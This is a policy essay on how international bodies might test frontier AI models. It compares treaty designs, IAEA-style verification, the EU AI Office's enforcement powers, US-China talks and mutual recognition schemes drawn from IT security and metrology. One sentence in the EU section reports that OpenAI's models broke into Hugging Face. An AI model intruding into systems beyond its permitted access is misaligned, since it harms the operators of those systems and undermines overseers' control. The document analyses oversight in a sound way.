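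A harder question is whether the institutes must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that tests for dangerous abilities are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably no help to someone building a biological weapon, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. If the institutes have to prove danger before they can order a pause, they will need far more convincing tests, such as a trial of whether novices succeed with the model's help. Other researchers would make the developer prove safety, as in some other high-risk industries. Nobody can yet do that for a frontier model, so a strict version of this rule would block every model above the threshold.

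Scholefield and colleagues also describe two designs that avoid some of these problems. Under a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify countries rather than models, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The organisation would therefore not need access to any model. In other proposals, a joint international laboratory would be the only place allowed to build the most powerful models. It would have access to them, but it would be judging its own work. The conditional treaty does not exempt such a laboratory.

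Governments and researchers were still discussing the idea in 2026. In September, Canada's AI minister raised the idea of an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, makes a more modest recommendation. Countries would begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly so that the evidence becomes comparable, and existing bodies would still do the testing.

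### Who would decide, and who would pay

Neither of the two main designs specifies how to settle disagreements between the institutes, and the rule chosen would matter a great deal. Suppose ten institutes assess a model independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of judging a safe model dangerous and an 80 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous one.

| Rule for ordering a pause | Chance of pausing a safe model | Chance of pausing a dangerous model |
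|---|---|---|
| Any one institute can order it | 40% | Almost 100% |
| At least six have to agree | Almost 0% | 97% |
| At least six, including the institute of the developer's home country | Almost 0% | 78% |
| All ten have to agree | Almost 0% | 11% |

These figures are invented, and institutes that use the same methods would make many of the same mistakes. But a majority rule does better than either extreme. The third row assumes the home institute is as honest as the others. If its government told it to always protect the country's own company, a veto would reduce the chance of a pause to zero.

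The IAEA offers one way to limit the damage from vetoes. Its 35-member board takes most decisions by majority, and no single country can block a finding that a state has broken the rules. The board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members do have vetoes. A testing body could likewise let its staff or a majority of institutes publish a finding and leave the penalty to governments. Other countries would then at least know about the danger. But the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, are both permanent members, so either could veto penalties against itself if the testing body relied on the council to impose them.

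IAEA members pay according to a scale based largely on national wealth. The same arrangement would make the United States the largest contributor to a testing body, so it could pressure the body by withholding money as well as models. Fees from developers would reduce this dependence, but the companies would then be paying the body that tests them.

### How far the IAEA is a precedent

For nuclear material, IAEA inspectors can draw up a balance. The material unaccounted for at a plant is

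opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. This check works because everyone agrees on the unit and stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the plant.

Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium in a common unit and detect theft by checking whether any is missing. Neither method works for a frontier model. Dangerous ability has no agreed unit, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy cannot be added to a score in biology. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Inspectors also know what plutonium can do before they measure it, whereas the purpose of testing a model is to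 find out what it can do.

The nearest equivalent to the nuclear balance is an account of computing power. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its owner declares work that accounts for 285,000, inspectors can ask about the other 15,000. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss estimating the total from measurements such as power use. Such an account could reveal an undeclared training run, but not what the resulting model could do. It also would not reliably catch someone running a stolen copy of a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

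Belfield answers critics who call AI "intangible" by arguing that training needs huge, expensive and visible data centres, much as enriching uranium needs centrifuges. He is right about training, and the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for monitoring who trains large models, but a poor one for testing them, because the agency has never had to decide how dangerous an unfamiliar object is.

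The IAEA is more useful as an example of how an international inspectorate grows. It began in 1957 with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. According to Belfield, its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years later, and 178 countries are now members. The agency also helps its members use nuclear technology, which gave states a reason to join besides fear. Belfield would similarly have the AI agency provide computing power and training to countries that lack them, alongside its inspections.

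### What an inspector would need to check

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into four questions. Did the developer produce its declared models and outputs as it says? Do those models have the required properties, such as a score below some limit on a test? Can the owners of known data centres account for all the computing done there? And is anyone hiding other data centres?

Even a testing body that never looked for hidden data centres would have to confirm that the variant a developer releases is the one it approved. SecureBio, for example, tested more than one variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with different safeguards. An inspector could give the approved copy and the public service the same prompts and compare their answers, but a model's output can vary slightly from run to run even with identical settings. Baker and colleagues examine how to control this variation, among other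 practical problems.

They describe six ways of verifying compliance, which they call layers because each could catch a violation that the others missed:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
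| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measured activity with the declared work and repeat part of it | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Some people lie well |
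| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by human, cyber and other means | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could use the last three methods with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. An inspectorate set up now would therefore depend mainly on what people tell it.

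The layers are also not fully independent. If whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose 78 per cent of violations. But a government that confined the secret to twenty trusted people would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

The study covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes smaller projects such as retraining a published model to remove its safeguards. Even perfect verification that a developer had followed the rule would not show that the rule was a good one.

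### The EU AI Office

The European Union is the closest existing case of states pooling their authority over frontier models. Its 27 members share one AI law, the AI Act, and the European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect on that date. The Office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. It can require a developer to take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*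 (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

The EU has answered the questions the two research proposals leave open. The Office or experts the Commission appoints do the testing, and the EU pays for it. They can use an ordinary software connection to the model or ask for deeper access, including source code. The Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, but no single member can veto one. The members have also agreed on some of the dangers that matter, which the institute network has not done. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks developers of the most advanced models must address.

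So far the Office has mainly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By early December there was no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. This is not surprising after four months, because the Office normally evaluates a model when documents have not shown whether a developer complies, or when it suspects a serious risk across the EU.

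It may also have too few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). UK AISI has a much larger technical team but cannot compel developers to give it access.

A developer that wants European customers has to cooperate with the Office, wherever it is based. But one that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, may fall outside the Act. The Office can also be slow to learn of a problem. Gao reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

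A new treaty body would have fewer advantages than the EU's AI Office. The EU already had a parliament, courts, a budget and a single market when it began regulating frontier models, and its members were used to following common rules. Other countries could copy the AI Office's powers into their own law more easily than they could form a similar union.

### What the United Nations does

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess existing research and summarise it in an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments, companies and researchers discuss AI policy at the Dialogue, which is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

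Neither tests models or has a right of access to them. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews studies and does no research of its own. The panel could still help a future testing body. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who found that a shared scientific understanding came before progress on climate and biodiversity. If the panel could get American, Chinese and other experts to agree on what a test result means, negotiators would have one fewer disagreement to resolve.

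### Speed, secrecy and staff

Treaties take a long time to agree, and AI models change quickly in the meantime. The EU needed two years after the AI Act entered into force to start enforcing its rules on frontier models, even though it did not have to set up a new organisation or persuade a rival power. Some researchers therefore prefer a framework convention like the UN's climate convention, in which states first agree on general aims and add the obligations later through protocols. This would let states start early, but the climate talks show that the protocols can take just as long. A better remedy is to keep technical details out of the treaty, as Scholefield and colleagues do with the threshold. Baker and colleagues add that a shock can speed up diplomacy, as the Cuban missile crisis did. That may be true, but a body that depended on such a shock would be set up only after the first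 disaster.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. An international tester with full access would hold the weights that thieves want most, along with methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. The body could reduce the risk by testing on the developer's premises, splitting the work between teams and publishing only conclusions, but it could not do the most sensitive tests. Since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. No American government is likely to let international staff take part in that work. The US could report the result to the body, but the other members would have to trust that report.

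The shortage of skilled testers counts both for and against a single body. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 40 per cent of the 24 countries it looked at had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and similar tests. A shared body could do work for the other countries that they cannot do themselves. But it would recruit from the same small pool as the national institutes and the developers, which can pay more. Institutes could lend it staff for a few years at a time, and these people would bring back what they had learned. At first, though, each loan would weaken an institute that is already testing models to build up a body that has not yet started.

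No design removes the testing body's dependence on the countries where the developers are based. Even with a treaty, a request like the White House's in September could cut off access, though it would do more political harm to the government that made it. Belfield's chip penalty would make such a request more harmful for most countries, but not for the United States.

### China

The two main designs differ on whether China would be a member. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be ineffective without both China and the United States. Belfield sees the appeal of putting every country with a frontier developer under the same rules, but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at American controls on chip exports, and fears of Chinese spying.

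The main drawback of excluding China from a testing body is that the body could not test Chinese models before release. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so any institute can test the models afterwards, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so only a test before release can prevent harm from these models. Members would also hesitate to pause their own companies' work if Chinese companies could carry on.

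The threat of withholding chips may also stop working against China, its main target, if Chinese chipmakers catch up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

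Including China has its own risks. A good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is close to instructions for one, and American officials accuse China of hacking into critical infrastructure. The Asia Society therefore considers cyberattack a particularly sensitive subject for talks. It thinks the use of AI to make nuclear or biological weapons may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants others to gain that ability. A body could also let China work on definitions and warnings without giving it access to unreleased American models, though China would then have little reason to offer its own models. Even limited contact can be useful to the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

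It is not clear whom either country would send. In the United States, CAISI has the expertise but no power over releases, while the security agencies have authority but less experience testing models. In China, several ministries share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The Asia Society thinks this "expertise-authority gap" helps explain why agreements between leaders have led to so little practical work. Diplomats and White House staff without technical expertise ran the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society expects the new talks to take at least one to two years and to produce limited arrangements rather than a treaty.

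Leaders agreed on those talks in Beijing in May 2026. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

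This would be the first exchange between the two governments about testing itself, but it had not been confirmed when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent stressed an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Sharing general advice on testing would also be a much smaller step than letting a foreign inspector examine a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

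## Accepting one another's tests without a single tester

Under a mutual recognition agreement, governments accept one another's test results in place of their own, without setting up a common tester. Each country keeps its own institute, and the members agree on minimum rules and check one another's work. These checks matter because a government that accepts a foreign result usually has not seen the test. Two arrangements have worked this way for over twenty years, one for the security of IT products and one for physical measurements.

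### Security certificates that count abroad

The Common Criteria are shared rules for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer states what its product protects against. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that claim, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other members accept the certificate, so the manufacturer does not have to repeat the evaluation in each country.

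About thirty countries belong. Some both issue and accept certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined the second group in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A country without a testing body can therefore benefit from other countries' testing.

Before a country in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement can issue certificates that the other members accept, certifiers from other member countries observe how it works. The arrangement's *Operating Procedures* (2004) describe this "shadow certification". Each visitor must have at least two years' experience as a certifier and know how their own country accredits laboratories. The visitors study the newcomer's policies and procedures, then spend two weeks on site.

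The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and evaluators examine a product more thoroughly at each one. Members now generally recognise certificates only up to level 2, or up to the requirements of a profile they have agreed for that type of product. If a certificate goes further, the other members recognise the evaluation only up to that limit, as Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Members may also refuse recognition when a product will protect classified information.

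The best-known failure came to light in 2017, when researchers showed that widely used Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Evaluators had missed the flaw even though they tested the chips at Common Criteria level 5, well above the ceiling for recognition. Peer checks can confirm that a country applies the common method properly, but the method may still miss flaws.

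Some members have made closer arrangements among themselves. ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement* links the French and German schemes for fixed-time tests, in which evaluators have a set period to look for weaknesses. The two countries' agencies promise to keep their levels of assurance comparable and maintain trust in each other's technical judgement. The EU has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has published procedures for running it alongside the global arrangement. These bilateral and regional deals supplement the multilateral one, much as Verdier found in nuclear non-proliferation.

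### Laboratories that measure the same object

National metrology institutes maintain their countries' standards for mass, length, temperature and other quantities. In October 1999 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) opened a recognition arrangement for their directors to sign. The BIPM, the international bureau that coordinates the work, reports that institutes from 64 member states, 36 associated states and economies, and four international organisations had signed by the end of 2025.

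The arrangement rests on key comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same object or equivalent samples. Experts derive a reference value from the results. If laboratory *i* measured *x*ᵢ and the reference value is *x*ᵣ, its deviation is

*d*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵣ.

The BIPM publishes this deviation with its uncertainty. If laboratory A finds a weight 3 micrograms heavier than the reference value and laboratory B finds it 2 micrograms lighter, anyone can see that their measurements differ by 5 micrograms.

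A laboratory outside the main comparison can still join through a partner that took part. If laboratory B measured 2 micrograms below the reference value in the main comparison, and laboratory C later measures 4 micrograms more than B in a regional one, C's result is about 2 micrograms above the reference value, with some added uncertainty. In November 2026, for example, the BIPM announced in *Calibration and Measurement Capabilities* that the Italian and Portuguese institutes had compared their calibrations of hydrometers, which measure the density of liquids, and linked the results to a wider comparison.

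Each laboratory also declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from its own region review the claim first, then experts from other regions, and it enters the public database only after all the reviewing regions approve it. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) adds that peers review each institute's quality management at least every five years and may visit. Reviewers do send claims back. The BIPM reports that in 2026 they were still waiting for revisions to 27 earlier chemistry and biology claims from Africa and two from the Asia-Pacific region, while 311 new or revised claims had arrived.

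In CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), the directors agreed that their arrangement was not a treaty and created no binding rights or obligations. Only the institutes take part, so a regulator in the same country need not accept the certificates. Each laboratory is solely responsible for its own measurements, and an institute can leave with six months' notice.

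Even this arrangement has weaknesses. The CIPM describes a reference value as close to the true value but not necessarily the best estimate of it, so laboratories can agree and all be slightly wrong. Some disagreements also remain unresolved, and in 2003 the CIPM decided that those from supplementary comparisons should appear beside the laboratories' claims in the database.

The reviews also take a lot of work. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons and over 24,000 claims. The members had largely carried out the group's recommendations by the end of 2018, according to OECD's *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*. But the number of claims kept growing, to 26,448 by November 2026.

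### What carries over to frontier models

Comparison rounds transfer best to AI testing. The institute network's joint exercises already resemble such rounds, but the exercises have been occasional trials and have not produced a standing public record of how far each institute's scores usually differ from the others'. A government could use such a record to decide how much to adjust a foreign result before relying on it.

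A reference value would be harder to justify. The ability to attack networks has no agreed unit, and an average of ten scores would count institutes that made little effort as much as those that found out what the model could really do. When there is no suitable reference value, metrologists report the differences between pairs of laboratories, as the BIPM explains. If ten institutes test the same model, their ten results give all 45 differences without 45 separate trials.

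A useful comparison of institutes depends on the choice of model and test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the institute network's guidance, warns evaluators about "saturated" tests, which no longer distinguish between strong models. Such tests can also hide differences between institutes. Two institutes that ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would probably both report near-perfect success, even if one of them had tested much less carefully. A model that succeeds about half the time would make such differences easier to see. Open-weight models would let every institute take part, but institutes that agree on an older model may differ on a newer one that makes better use of a large computing budget.

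Peer visits can also be used for AI testing. UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, so peers visiting for two weeks could watch a whole test and inspect the logs. The staff exchanges that Britain has discussed with the United States and Canada could serve the same purpose.

The five-year review cycle would be too slow for frontier AI. A cycle that began in November 2021 would have started a year before the launch of ChatGPT and ended with GPT-6.2 Astra. Certifying each model would also be difficult, because developers change them so often. It makes more sense for members to recognise an institute's competence to test for a particular danger, and to renew that recognition perhaps once a year. The institute would send its partners a separate result for each model. Members would also need a rule for when a modified model requires a new test.

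A second difference is the need for secrecy. Metrologists can publish their procedures in detail because a weight stays the same whether or not its owner has read them. The organisers of a comparison round for AI models would have to keep many of the tasks private and replace those that leak, which would make each round more expensive.

Governments will also keep judgements about national security for themselves. Both precedents allow for this, but it is a bigger exception in AI testing, where cyberattack and biological weapons are among the main subjects. Another useful rule from metrology is that only one institute per country can be responsible for a given capability. In the United States, the National Security Agency and CAISI both assess models' cyber abilities, so partners would need to know which agency's result they were recognising.

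### A model tested in country A

Suppose a developer gives country A's institute an unreleased model. The institute spends four days testing whether the model can break into company networks. The developer plans to release the model four days after that. Country B's institute has no access to the model but has to decide whether A's result is good enough to use when it advises B's banks and hospitals.

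| Subject | What B must know | What A may refuse to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The kind of attack and attacker A had in mind | Secret intelligence behind that choice |
| Model | The exact version, its settings and which safeguards were active | The weights and the developer's trade secrets |
| Tasks | What they require, and how A built and checked them | The tasks and answers themselves |
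| Effort | The number of attempts, computing budget, tools and days of access | Prompts that defeat the safeguards |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and how far people checked automated judges | Transcripts that an attacker could follow |
| Result | The score, its margin of error and any known faults in the test | Details of flaws that the developer has not repaired |
| Independence | A's relationship with the developer, and any limits on what A can report | Unrelated commercial terms |
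| A's record | Its latest comparison results and peer review | Security details of its premises |

Much of the list follows the Canadian institute's advice in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The institute distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they tell trusted bodies such as other governments, and what they tell developers. If A found a way around the model's safeguards, it could therefore leave the method out of its public report but send it to B over a secure channel. If a set of questions is too dangerous to share even with B, A can explain how it made and validated them and supply some synthetic examples.

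Thurnherr (2025) stresses in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the factors behind such decisions change and that institutes should keep monitoring them. An agreement between A and B should therefore let them revise the list. A should also tell B when it has left something out. If A refuses to supply anything in the middle column, B can treat A's result as a warning but should not use it in place of its own test.

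The record of earlier comparisons helps B interpret the score. Suppose the model solves 40 of A's 100 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. In the last comparison round, B's institute scored 5 points higher than A's on the same model, with a standard error of 3 points. B would then expect a score of 45 if it ran the test itself. The standard error of that estimate is

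√(4.9² + 3²) ≈ 5.7,

so the 95 per cent range is roughly 34 to 56.

If B considers a score of 60 dangerous, it can accept A's result and conclude that the model is below that limit on this test. If B's limit is 30, it can conclude that the model is above the limit. If the limit is 50, B cannot tell, and it should ask A for more runs or the developer for access. The calculation assumes that the two institutes would differ on the new model about as much as they did on the old one, and B cannot be sure of that.

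In all three cases, B applies its own limit to A's measurement. B also needs to know whether the developer changes the model after the test. For example, a result for the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested would have misled anyone who thought it described the later, safer variant.

A and B would have only four days before release, so they would have to agree well before the test began on the form of the report, who could read it and which secure channel to use.

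### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper published by the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, proposes something close to this for UK AISI and the EU AI Office. The two would share methods and research and align how they set and measure risk thresholds, with the aim of "mutual risk measurement recognition". They could still tailor the thresholds. As in metrology, each side would recognise the other's measurements without having to adopt its limits.

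The British–Canadian renewal of October 2026 is a smaller step, because the two countries plan to work on interoperable rules but did not promise to accept each other's test results.

Developers would like fewer repeated checks. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for annual independent audits of whether developers follow their safety rules, under common standards that would allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". Recognising these audits should be easier than recognising tests of a model's abilities, because an auditor can check documents and procedures without secret tasks. OpenAI also proposes that CAISI certify private assessors and that clear thresholds determine when a new version of a model needs another evaluation.

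Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a similar proposal for Britain, in which UK AISI would help set the requirements for private testing firms and the national accreditation service, UKAS, would certify the firms that meet them. Many national accreditation services already recognise one another's work through international arrangements, so UKAS certification might eventually help British test reports be accepted abroad. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats membership of such an arrangement as one sign that a country is ready for mutual recognition in AI. Membership is a weak sign, since a country can belong without ever having tested a frontier model.

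These plans could take years. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives governments a roadmap with verification systems in months 24 to 48 and cross-border integration in months 36 to 60. The metrology institutes began with provisional results from comparisons made since about 1988, rather than waiting for a full set of new ones. AI institutes could likewise use the joint exercises of 2024 and 2025 to decide which differences to examine first, although the scores are too old to support recognition.

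*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluation could make countries' rules more compatible and lower barriers for new companies. Recognising one another's tests would help small developers most, because they can least afford to take ten different ones, but it would also give every developer a reason to look for the easiest test.

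### The least demanding tester

If members must accept one another's results, a developer can take its model to the institute that tests least thoroughly. Suppose nine institutes each have an 80 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability and a tenth has a 40 per cent chance. If the developer chooses the tenth, all ten countries rely on the weakest test. Faveri and colleagues call the wider problem "regulatory venue shopping" and present consistent rules across countries as a way to prevent it.

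A short test with few questions is more convenient for a developer close to a release date, even one that isn't trying to hide anything. Institutes that rely on developers for voluntary access also have a reason to keep them happy, just as the commercial laboratories that carry out Common Criteria evaluations have a reason to please the manufacturers who pay them.

Supporters of recognition can reply that peer review exposes a weak tester. The organisers of a comparison round could prepare ten models, each with a hidden ability, and require each institute to find at least eight of the abilities. An institute that finds each ability half the time would have a 5.5 per cent chance of passing, while one that finds nine in ten would have a 93 per cent chance. Requiring institutes to pass two such rounds would catch more weak ones but also fail more good ones, because the chances of passing would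 fall to 0.3 per cent and 86 per cent.

One weakness of this reply is that an institute may take great care in a comparison round and much less in its everyday work. Reviewers can reduce this problem by reading the logs of randomly chosen ordinary tests and by repeating some tests once the model is public. They cannot repeat every test, however, because the public version will usually have its safeguards on.

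Reviewers may also hesitate to fail an important partner. Nine institutes would find it awkward to suspend the American one while their own access depended partly on the US government. Publishing comparison results helps because each government can then discount a weak institute's scores without persuading the others to suspend it.

Members can also limit how much they recognise, as the Common Criteria countries do. They might accept one another's automated question sets but recognise cyber tests on agents only from institutes that have passed a comparison round in that field. To stop developers from choosing the easiest institute, the members could assign models to institutes, although a developer could refuse the assignment if testing is voluntary.

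In 2026, Washington left developers less choice of tester for the most capable American models than the objection assumes. The danger then is that the only institute with access does a poor job and its partners have no other result to compare with its findings. Regular comparison rounds on other models would at least show the partners beforehand how far to trust that institute.
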